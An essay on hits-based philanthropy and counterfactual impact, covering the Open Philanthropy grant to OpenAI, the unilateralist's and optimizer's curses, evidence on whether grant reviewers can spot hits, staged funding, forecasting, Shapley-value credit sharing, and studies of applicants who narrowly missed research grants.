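In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI was not a niche project, since it was already advancing the state of the art in AI, but the grant was an attempt to steer it. Open Philanthropy (2017) defended the grant's size partly by saying that it would invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

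Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, and visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work to make AI systems do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI was probably good in itself, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It expected that, if AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

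The published case did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI progress. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference and whether OpenAI seemed to be a positive force.

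In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft invested $13 billion. In 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Altman testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, that he returned on condition that the old board leave (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Some defenders of the grant think it may be the best that Open Philanthropy ever made, because it bought people worried about AI risk a say in a leading company for very little money. Critics think that the influence on safety was disappointing, that the partnership made OpenAI look more responsible than it was, and that it encouraged people concerned about AI risk to work there, where some of them helped to build more powerful models. In 2023 the board was able to dismiss the chief executive but could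 not keep him out, which fits either view. Karnofsky later said that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, but that it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He also distinguished the effect of the money from the value of taking part in OpenAI's early decisions.

Whether OpenAI would have taken a different course without Open Philanthropy's $30 million depends partly on how much other money it had. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024), so the $30 million was roughly a fifth of the total. When Musk withheld funding in late 2017, another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations. Altman testified that he and his co-founder Greg Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors. This suggests that OpenAI could have found at least part of the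 $30 million elsewhere, although both accounts come from people defending OpenAI against Musk.

The most detailed argument about this is in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. One commenter, who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed the commercial shift that many of its critics dislike.

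Another participant replied that frontier research is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million per draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of an impressive model. At these illustrative odds, the last $30 million of the non-profit's total of about $135 million would have raised the chance of at least one success from 65% to 74%. The first commenter thought this was a bad analogy, because OpenAI needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million, and investors often pay for smaller milestones and a good story.

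The first commenter is more convincing that OpenAI would have survived without the grant than that the grant didn't speed it up. OpenAI could have survived without the money and still reached its results a little later. If a day of preparation is worth the invented figure of $1 billion, bringing advanced AI forward by 43 minutes would cost the world as much as the whole grant.

The board seat is at least as hard to assess. The first commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that any board member's effect is difficult to establish. Altman had apparently offered the seat as a friendly invitation, without pressing for the money, so Open Philanthropy might have gained much of the same influence with a smaller grant that did less to speed up OpenAI.

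### When the most optimistic funder decides

Open Philanthropy didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the grant, and the same is true of most grants. When any one of several people can go ahead with a project, the person who thinks best of it decides, which can be a problem even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, which multiplied and became a major pest.

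In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each of N funders estimates a project's true value with an independent random error. If p is the probability that one funder mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors in funders' estimates follow a bell curve, and the project's true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, then p, the chance that a given funder judges the project to be beneficial, is about 16%. If the project needs only one funder, the counterfactual share of the harm for anyone who funds it equals the probability that nobody else would have.

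| Funders who could act | Chance that at least one funds the project | Chance that no other funder would have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 58% | 50% |
| 20 | 97% | 4% |

With 20 funders, each one that backs the project can truthfully say that the project would almost certainly have gone ahead without its grant. But if all 20 had refused, there would have been no harm. Replaceability therefore reduces the blame a single funder can assign to its own grant, but not the harm the funders cause together.

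Funders who cannot consult each other can reduce the risk of funding a harmful project by being more demanding. Each should ask how good the project is likely to be, assuming no other funder is willing to pay for it. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, two funders do best if each acts only when its estimate of the project's value is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four funders, the threshold rises to about one standard deviation.

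Some hits-based funders deliberately don't require consensus, because unusual ideas rarely get it. The unilateralist's curse does not show that they should require it. If everyone must agree, the most pessimistic person decides, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. If five people must all approve a project as good as the last one was bad, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. A majority vote among the same five would make the wrong decision about either project only 3% of the time, provided that their errors are independent. But people who work in the same field, read the same essays or live in the same house probably make some of the same mistakes.

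How much a funder should worry also depends on who can correct an error later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, describes a researcher whose computer search finds a possible malaria drug but also warns of side effects. The researcher should probably pass the drug on, because later stages of development are meant to catch such dangers. Innovators in a market should likewise often try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong sees the greatest need for caution with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. But he thinks small companies have less to worry about than large ones, because a large company can make a harmful product so popular that regulators cannot easily remove it. By this reasoning, the argument checker is less of a concern until a large company copies it.

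*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and argues that conformity would slow progress. It cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among people who were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better, but they suspect that people remember mavericks' successes more easily than their failures, which may have been more frequent but less extreme. A commenter on the LessWrong essay added that somebody else would have invented the machine gun slightly later, whereas some future inventions might end human history. If one did, the fact that somebody else would have invented it later would not limit the damage.

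The case for acting without consensus is strong when the worst likely result is a wasted $200,000, and weak when the project could do great, irreversible harm. A foundation could let one enthusiastic staff member decide whether the argument checker might be a hit, but ask several independent people whether it could be dangerous. If nine other foundations have already turned the project down, the foundation should also find out why. They may have lacked the staff to read the proposal, or they may have seen a danger that the tenth has missed.

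## Whether funders can recognise hits in advance

A foundation that cannot tell good proposals from bad ones earns the average return on the proposals it receives. The hits-based reply can still work if that average is high enough, but otherwise the foundation has to choose better than chance.

### How much skill the reply needs

The favourable case assumed that 1% of $200,000 grants become hits worth $1 billion and that 20% of this value is counterfactual, which gives an expected return of $10 per dollar. If only 0.2% of the proposals a foundation receives are potential hits, choosing at random gives an expected return of $2 per dollar. The foundation would need about 1,150 grants, costing $230 million, for a 90% chance of at least one hit, compared with 230 grants at the 1% rate.

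Suppose the foundation receives 1,000 proposals, of which two would become hits, and can afford 100 grants. To reach a hit rate of 1%, it has to fund one of the two on average, five times as many as it would by choosing at random. This would add $160 million to the expected counterfactual impact of $20 million in grants. Even doubling the random rate from 0.2% to 0.4% would add $40 million, far more than it costs to read 1,000 proposals carefully.

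A foundation can reach a 1% hit rate without being able to predict which projects will succeed. If 800 of the proposals are plainly hopeless, it can reject those and fund 100 of the remaining 200 at random. But this works only if neither of the potential hits looks hopeless.

### What review scores predict

The best evidence on selection comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose panels of scientists score grant applications. In a 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed each one. Science in the Classroom reprints the study with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?*

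Among applicants with similar fields, publications, earlier grants and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points out of 100) went with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The panels had therefore noticed something that was not in the applicants' CVs, and it was most useful for predicting the biggest successes. Most of the difference was among the very best scores. Applications near the top led to about twice as many of these most-cited papers as applications ten points lower, but there was almost no difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

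In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and fund some of them by lottery.

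Both findings can be true because grants with better scores do get more citations on average, but individual grants vary widely. In the data of Fang and colleagues, a score ten points better went with about 96 more citations, a third of the average for all the grants that Li and Agha studied. But a typical grant was about 600 citations away from what its score would predict, so a funder learns little about any one grant from its score. With over 100,000 grants, researchers can detect even a relationship this weak. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, suspects that the results diverge partly because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, while Li and Agha measured proportional differences. He thinks the second approach suits such skewed data better, but that the scores don't look very informative in either study.

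The share of variation explained can mislead a hits-based funder. Suppose half of all proposals have a 1% chance of becoming a hit and the other half have a 0.2% chance. Knowing which half a proposal is in explains less than 0.3% of the variation in who succeeds, because nearly all proposals in both halves fail. But if a hit returns $1,000 per dollar granted and failures return nothing, grants in the better half return an average of $10 per dollar, and grants in the worse half return $2. So scores could still be very useful even if they explain only 1% of the variation, as Fang and colleagues found.

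Neither study includes rejected proposals. A rejected project usually lacks the money to produce comparable results, so researchers cannot tell whether the panel was right to reject it. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH was systematically turning away the best ideas, since funded grants with better scores tended to have better results. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the pattern continues below the funding cut-off.

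Clancy describes a rare chance to test whether funders can recognise hits in advance. In 2009 a US stimulus law gave the NIH money for projects it would normally have rejected. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) found that 4% of these projects produced a paper among the most-cited 5% in their study, compared with 7% of normally funded projects. Academic journals offer another test, because a paper that one journal rejects often appears in another. Three leading medical journals rejected all 14 of the papers that later received the most citations in a sample of their submissions.

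On this evidence, good reviewers might roughly double the hit rate, which would raise the return in the example from $2 to $4 per dollar. They may be better at removing hopeless proposals, but nobody has measured this reliably. It is also unclear how far the results apply to niche AI projects. NIH applicants are mostly established scientists with previous results, and a highly cited paper may be one that somebody else was about to write.

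### Who judges the proposal

The NIH studies used the combined scores of whole panels, so they could not show which reviewers judged well. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, obtained individual scores from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. Their data cover 16,636 reviews of 5,769 proposals, including rejected ones. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's publications, and counted the closest quarter of reviews as expert. They followed the funded projects for at least five years.

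They still had no results for the rejected proposals, so they corrected for this statistically using reviewers' workloads. They argue that busy reviewers make less reliable funding decisions but don't affect the quality of the research. The correction could fail if, for example, a popular funding call both increases reviewers' workloads and attracts weaker proposals.

With this correction, when the reviewer was an expert on the topic, a score one step worse on a five-step scale was associated with 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores did not reliably predict anything. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over what the foundation funded, but they were no better at predicting results.

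Experts' low scores were usually accurate, but many of the projects they scored highest did poorly. The experts may have overrated the importance of their own field, or deliberately promoted it. In an experiment described by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, evaluators instead gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. They also marked down highly novel proposals, and Franzoni and colleagues found no sign that experts favoured novelty. Funders therefore cannot count on specialists to recognise a promising idea if it is unusual.

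The Danish result suggests that the foundation should ask a specialist which proposals to reject and be sceptical of the specialist's enthusiasm. But accuracy on average is not enough when impact is heavy-tailed. A reviewer who correctly rejects 798 proposals and wrongly rejects two is highly accurate on average, even if those two were the only potential hits.

The Danish foundation did not assign reviewers at random, so the study cannot establish that expertise causes better predictions. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026), from the same group, addresses that question.

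### Tolerating early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

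In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) use this story to introduce another way of finding hits, which is to choose a person and let them take risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, funds scientists for five years at a time without tying them to a particular project. The first review is lenient, in that a scientist's publications did not affect renewal until the end of the second term.

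Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, weighting the data to make the groups as similar as possible. The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

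The extra flops fit the idea that these scientists took more risks, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scientists also published 39% more papers. Flops therefore probably made up about the same share of their work as of the comparison group's, though this comparison is rough because the researchers estimated the two figures in different ways. The increase in top papers is more striking.

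It is hard to know how much of that increase came from tolerance. Universities nominate candidates for the institute, and its judges may be good at recognising scientists who are about to branch out. Azoulay and colleagues matched the groups on past work but could not rule this out. The Howard Hughes scientists also had more money, and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. If the institute spends twice as much on each scientist, getting nearly twice as many top papers does not make its funding more cost-effective. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work outside a narrow elite.

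There is similar evidence from venture capital. Azoulay and colleagues cite Tian and Wang, who found that startups were more innovative when their investors were more tolerant of failure. But here too, these investors may have chosen more inventive companies.

Waiting for results is also risky in a fast-moving field. The two groups of scientists published at about the same rate for three years, and the Howard Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five. A one-year grant for the argument checker would end long before a comparable benefit appeared. A five-year grant might produce something better, but a large company could have released its own version by then.

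### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder whose estimates are right on average will usually be disappointed by the proposal it chooses. Suppose a foundation receives 30 proposals, each with an expected counterfactual impact of $400,000, or $2 per dollar spent. Its estimation errors average zero and have a standard deviation of $400,000. The best-looking proposal will then seem to be worth about $1.2 million, or $6 per dollar, because it is the one the foundation has overestimated most.

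Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The disappointment grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. It shrinks when the best option is far ahead of the rest, though more slowly than they first thought. If three options are each one standard deviation of the error apart, a funder picks the best one 73% of the time. The average disappointment is then 0.54 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 from their original figure of 0.22.

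If all the estimates are equally noisy, the funder should still choose the highest. But a funder who compares noisy estimates with reliable ones can choose wrongly. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which reads 60, but each contains 45 coins. Anyone who takes the box labelled 60 therefore gets fewer coins than the reliably labelled box holds.

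The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If V is the estimate and m is the average for such projects, the corrected value is

α·V + (1 − α)·m, where α = 1 / (1 + (s_error / s_true)²)

Here s_error is the standard deviation of the errors, and s_true is the standard deviation of the projects' true values. Suppose a funder estimates that the argument checker will return $10 per dollar, and similar projects return $2 on average. If s_error equals s_true, α is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is $6. If s_error is twice s_true, α is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is $3.60. A foundation that requires a return of at least $5 per dollar should fund the project in the first case and reject it in the second.

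titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice between 15 well-understood charities and 15 speculative ones that were no better or worse on average. The estimates for the speculative charities had errors four times as large. The top-ranked charity was speculative 93% of the time, and usually the best-looking of the well-understood charities was really the better choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities altogether would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

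This is a serious problem for hits-based funding, which favours the projects whose value is hardest to estimate. But the simulation assumes that the charities' true values follow a bell curve. When true values are heavy-tailed, an extraordinary estimate is more likely to belong to an extraordinary project, so the curse is weaker. titotal adds that the curse is stronger when the errors are heavy-tailed.

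For AI projects, both probably are. Suppose true values and errors each follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If a project appears to be 1,000 times as good as the median project, the corrected estimate is about 32 times, with an even chance that the project is better than that. It is still an excellent project, but the foundation has overestimated it roughly thirtyfold.

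The correction is hard to apply because a foundation never sees the true values of its grants, so it has to guess how much those values vary and how large its errors are. As titotal warns, these guesses could make the final estimate worse. But a foundation that makes no correction is in effect assuming that its estimates contain no errors.

### Track records and specialists

Coefficient Giving says it cannot be certain how best to find hits, but it publishes the principles it uses. It wants grantees to have clear goals, and will not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. Its staff consider how much a project would achieve if everything went well and how much damage it could do if badly misguided. They also look for people with strong track records, because one of the organisation's most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results.

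A past hit is good evidence of skill, but a past failure is weak evidence against it. Suppose one founder in ten has a 5% chance of a hit with each project, and the rest have a 0.5% chance. If the foundation knows nothing about a founder, it should estimate their chance at 0.95%. After one hit, its estimate for the founder's next project triples to 2.9%, while after one failure it falls only to 0.93%. Since nearly all applicants have no hits, their records will not help the foundation much to choose between them.

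Spectacular success can also come from recklessness. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites Denrell and Liu (2012), who show that top performers are not always the most impressive when extreme results indicate unreliability. A founder who got very rich on one wild bet may be less skilled than one who has done moderately well five times.

Some hits-based funders, including Coefficient Giving, do not require consensus. Coefficient Giving's senior leaders formally approve its grants but often defer to the specialists who know a field best. Experienced staff can approve some grants at their own discretion, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

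Whether this beats a vote depends on how much money the funder has. Suppose each of five specialists, judging independently, has a 30% chance of championing a potential hit and a 5% chance of championing any other proposal. This assumes they are much better at recognising hits than the NIH evidence suggests. The foundation again receives 1,000 proposals, two of which are potential hits.

| Rule | Proposals funded | Cost | Share of hits found | Hit rate |
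|---|---|---|---|---|
| One champion is enough | 227 | $45 million | 83% | 0.7% |
| Three of five must agree | 1 or 2 | $0.3 million | 16% | 22% |

A majority vote returns much more per dollar, but it misses five of every six hits. Funding projects with a single champion instead costs another $45 million and returns nearly $6 for each extra dollar. A rich foundation with few better uses for its money should therefore accept a single champion, while a small one should look for agreement first. Real specialists share many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote would perform worse in practice than it does here.

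Some direct evidence also favours discretion. NIH staff had funded about 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied despite poor scores, and these grants did better than their scores would have predicted. But staff might choose less well if they made such exceptions often.

### Several budgets and small first grants

A foundation can go further and give several specialists their own budgets. Each can find people the foundation would never hear about, and the others can still fund projects that one specialist overlooks. A study by Li (2017), summarised by Franzoni and colleagues, suggests that familiarity helps, since NIH panels were better at identifying strong proposals when they included permanent members who knew the applicant's research. The Howard Hughes institute instead delegates to universities, giving each so few nominations that it must decide whom it believes in most.

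If a foundation delegates its grantmaking to specialists, nobody compares one specialist's tenth-best proposal with another's best. The foundation will also struggle to learn which specialists are good. If ten of them make 20 grants each and every grant has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, one or two specialists will probably have a hit even if all ten are equally skilled. A foundation that then gives all its money to them may be rewarding luck.

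Small first grants let a funder learn more quickly. Suppose the foundation gives each of the 1,000 teams $20,000 for a pilot and pays another $180,000 to those that pass. If 80% of the potential hits and 10% of the others pass, the foundation spends $38 million and can expect a return of about $8 per dollar, compared with $2 if it funded every project in full. If the pilot is less informative, so that half of the hits and a quarter of the rest pass, the return falls to about $3.

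Development Innovation Ventures worked in such stages, and Coefficient Giving often gives more after early success. For example, Coefficient Giving was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns to make it easier to build housing in the United States. Many earlier attempts at reform had failed. Coefficient Giving increased its funding when the early activists proved more credible and influential than expected, and the movement has since won major changes to the law in California and New York.

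Staging works when early results predict later ones, as they may for the argument checker. If nobody wants to use a rough version, a polished one will probably fail too. Staging works badly for projects whose value appears late. The Howard Hughes scientists looked no better than the others for three years, so a strict test after two would have missed the benefit. The institute's lenient first review and demanding second one are a sensible compromise, but they mean funding failures for longer.

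### Forecasting what a grant will change

Funders can also write down how likely they think each outcome is. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) proposes a more formal system, which the organisation piloted with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Reviewers consider a project's possible outcomes separately instead of giving it a single score. The organisation hopes this will reduce the bias against risk in ordinary peer review, where a reviewer may mark a project down for being unlikely to work without considering how much success would matter.

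But funders need to forecast how much their money would change a project's chance of success, as well as whether the project will succeed. In 2026 the developers of an AI forecasting tool tried to supply both forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors at the end of July. For each proposal, they chose an outcome that would show use by outsiders before the end of 2028, such as a government body citing the work or a leading AI company using the team's tools in an official evaluation. The tool then estimated the chance of that outcome if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount, or all of it. The estimate for giving nothing allowed for other donors stepping in.

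A project can be likely to succeed and still gain little from a donation. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had the second-highest estimated chance of success with full funding, at 81%, but its chance without the donation was 78%. For ControlAI, a campaign group, a $1 million donation raised the estimated chance from 39% to 70%, the largest gain of the 18. AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, gained 10 percentage points, but it had asked for only $50,000. These gains are not directly comparable, because an official citation may matter much more or less than a politician's signature on a campaign statement.

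Nobody knows yet whether the forecasts are good, because the outcomes will not be known until the end of 2028. Even then, each proposal will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what would have happened with a different amount. The developers also had an interest in presenting their tool as useful.

A more basic limitation is that the exercise covered moderately likely events, with chances between 7% and 83%. A hit might have a chance of 1% or less, and a funder needs hundreds of resolved forecasts to learn whether its 1% estimates should have been 0.2%. It can check its judgement much sooner on intermediate steps, such as whether the argument checker will have 500 regular users after six months, which is useful if those steps are necessary for a hit. But many projects that reach 500 users will never become hits, so a funder could become very good at forecasting ordinary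 success but still be poor at recognising them.

### Signs that every funder can see

A strong track record, an expert's praise or a successful pilot makes a hit more likely, but it also makes other funders more likely to pay. The research on protein structures found a modest version of this pattern among scientists. The pattern may be stronger among funders, because a donor can copy another donor's judgement much more easily than a laboratory can copy an experiment.

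Suppose one project has a 1% chance of becoming a $1 billion hit, and is so obviously promising that there is a 90% chance another foundation would fund it. A second project has only a 0.2% chance of the same hit, but only a 20% chance of finding another funder. In both cases, 20% of the hit's value would not have happened without the team. Allowing for other funders, the obvious project returns $1 per dollar and the obscure one returns $1.60. A foundation that is very good at predicting success could therefore do less good than one that funds obscure projects with a fifth of the chance of success.

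However, this leaves out the money that the grant frees for the other foundation. If that foundation would spend it on something that returns $2 per dollar, the total return is $2.80 for the obvious project ($1 plus 90% of $2) and $2 for the obscure one ($1.60 plus 20% of $2). The obvious project is better whenever the freed money returns more than about $0.86 per dollar. Therefore, even if the easiest hits to spot are also the ones other funders are most likely to support, they are not necessarily bad grants.

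The freed money does much less good if the other foundation is short of staff and leaves it unspent. In that case, small funders are most useful when they know something that others do not. A specialist who has worked with the argument checker's three builders may have good reason to think they can finish it, even though their proposal looks like twenty others. This knowledge raises the expected hit rate without attracting rival funders, at least until the first version works and others can see that the builders are capable.

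## How to tell afterwards whether a hit was counterfactual

Suppose the argument checker succeeds, and a few years later millions of people use it. The foundation can now measure the project's gross impact, but it still cannot see what would have happened if it had kept its $200,000. To estimate that, it has to answer three questions:

1. Would the team have found other money?
2. If not, would somebody else have produced the same result?
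3. If not, would the wider effect have come about anyway, by some other route?

If the answer to any of these three questions is yes, and the delay would have been negligible, the grant changed almost nothing. Suppose the chance of a yes is 50% at each step. The grant's counterfactual share is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A foundation that asked only whether other funding was available would have estimated 50%.

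Most hits would usually have happened without the grant, but later, so it helps to estimate how much time the grant saved. Suppose that without it, the team would have found another donor and finished 12 months later than it did. A rival would have released an equally good tool after nine months, and ordinary chatbots would have had the same effect on users after two years. The grant's lead time is nine months, because the rival's tool would have come first. Evidence about one route can therefore only set an upper limit on the lead time, since another route might have been faster.

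Uncertainty shortens the expected lead further. If two independent routes are each equally likely to take 6 or 18 months, each takes 12 months on average, but the faster of the two takes only 9 on average.

### Dividing the credit

Even a funder who knew what would have happened without its grant would have to decide how to share credit with other funders. Suppose two funders support a project worth 10 units. If either would have paid for it alone, each has a counterfactual impact of 0. If the project needed both, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, and their claims add up to 20.

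The Shapley value, a rule from the mathematical study of cooperation, divides credit among the funders so that their shares always add up to exactly the 10 units that exist. A funder's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the funders could join one at a time.

| | A adds, if first | A adds, if second | A's Shapley value | A's counterfactual impact |
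|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either funder is enough | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

For any number of funders n, the Shapley value of funder i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes funder i. The term v(S) is the value the group would produce without i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

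*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that the Shapley value is a better measure of impact than the counterfactual. It is the only rule whose shares add up to the total, treat equal contributors equally, give nothing to those who never make a difference and ignore who came first. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so the counterfactual measure gives neither of them any credit, while the Shapley value gives them half each. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first copy does all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. The Shapley value still assigns each of them a tenth of the harm.

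Sempere also thinks that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if they share a project and 10 if they don't, but separate projects produce 20 units in total rather than 15. They could make the worse choice if each expects the other to choose the shared project. But if Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, her money adds 10 units through her own project and nothing through the shared one. The problem arises because they haven't talked to each other, and counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer once they have.

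The main objection to the Shapley value is that it can mislead a funder deciding what to do next. Suppose one funder has already paid for the project that needs only one of them. The second funder could join, for a Shapley value of 5, or pay for something else worth 4. It should pay for something else, because joining would add nothing. A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the first funder's payment is now fixed and no longer part of the calculation. That gives the right answer, but only because the Shapley value of a single remaining funder is its counterfactual impact.

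A case in *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the opposite error, in which people count too little of their impact. Four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty people alone. An equal share of the hundred is 25, so a rescuer who compared shares would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog essay, discusses this case and concludes that there is nothing wrong with counterfactual claims that add up to more than the total. For example, if two of three judges vote for a debater, the debater and both judges each made the difference to the win.

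Shapley values also depend on how finely one divides the contributors. In Sempere's example, a government's vaccination programme reaches 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, even though the events are the same. Shapley values can also assign credit to people who did nothing. If one indispensable team could have taken money from any of five foundations, each foundation gets a thirtieth of the credit, including the four that never paid.

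A follow-up, *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020), outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting systems, and concludes that every solution is unsatisfactory in some way. A foundation can reasonably use different measures for different purposes. To choose its next grant, it needs to estimate the counterfactual, taking into account how other funders will respond. When several foundations add up their joint achievements, using the Shapley value prevents them from counting the same hit several times.

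A Shapley calculation still requires difficult estimates of what would have happened. Estimating one funder's counterfactual impact requires considering only the scenario without that funder, while an exact Shapley calculation with 20 contributors requires a value for about a million different groups of contributors.

### Applicants who just missed

One way to find out what a grant changed is to compare people who got one with people who almost did. If an agency funds applications in order of their scores, the applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so any later difference between them is probably the effect of the money.

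Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. They found that winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, raised a scientist's output over five years by only one paper, or 7%. One likely reason is that losing applicants found other money, which Jacob and Lefgren could not observe directly. If so, 7% underestimates what research money achieves. But a funder's own decision changes less when the applicants it rejects find money elsewhere, so an estimate of that decision's effect should take the other money into account.

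*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) suggests that scientists who narrowly miss an NIH grant make up some of the money from the NIH itself. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant with 623 who narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, but in that time the near-miss group received only $0.29 million less per person from the NIH than the winners did. Over the next five years, the two groups' NIH funding did not differ significantly. The near-miss group did not get more than the winners from other funders.

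The near-miss scientists who stayed in the NIH system published as many papers as the winners, and a larger share of their papers were hits, meaning among the most-cited 5% in their field and year (16.1% against 13.3% over the first five years). Wang and colleagues tested whether this was only because weaker scientists had given up. They removed the winners with the worst records, enough to match the dropout rate, and the near-miss group still did better. They conclude that the setback itself probably helped those who persevered.

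Narrowly missing a grant also raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. If the scientists who disappeared produced no hits, their absence roughly cancels the higher hit rate of those who stayed, so the near-miss group produced about as many hit papers as the group that narrowly won grants. On this evidence, the grants did little to increase the total number of hits among borderline applicants, though they kept more people in research.

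*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 applicants who reached the last stage of a UK Medical Research Council competition, half of whom won, and used statistical weights to make the two groups comparable. Winning had no significant effect on publications or citations overall, though successful women received more citations than unsuccessful women. Winning did lead to much more research funding later. A foundation should therefore be careful about counting a grantee's later funding as a success, because some of that money might otherwise have gone to equally good people.

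Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 of the 451 rejected finalists because they had won an early-career award from another funder. That is sensible for a study of how awards affect careers, but a study of the Medical Research Council's own counterfactual impact would have to include these people, because they are the ones for whom the council was replaceable.

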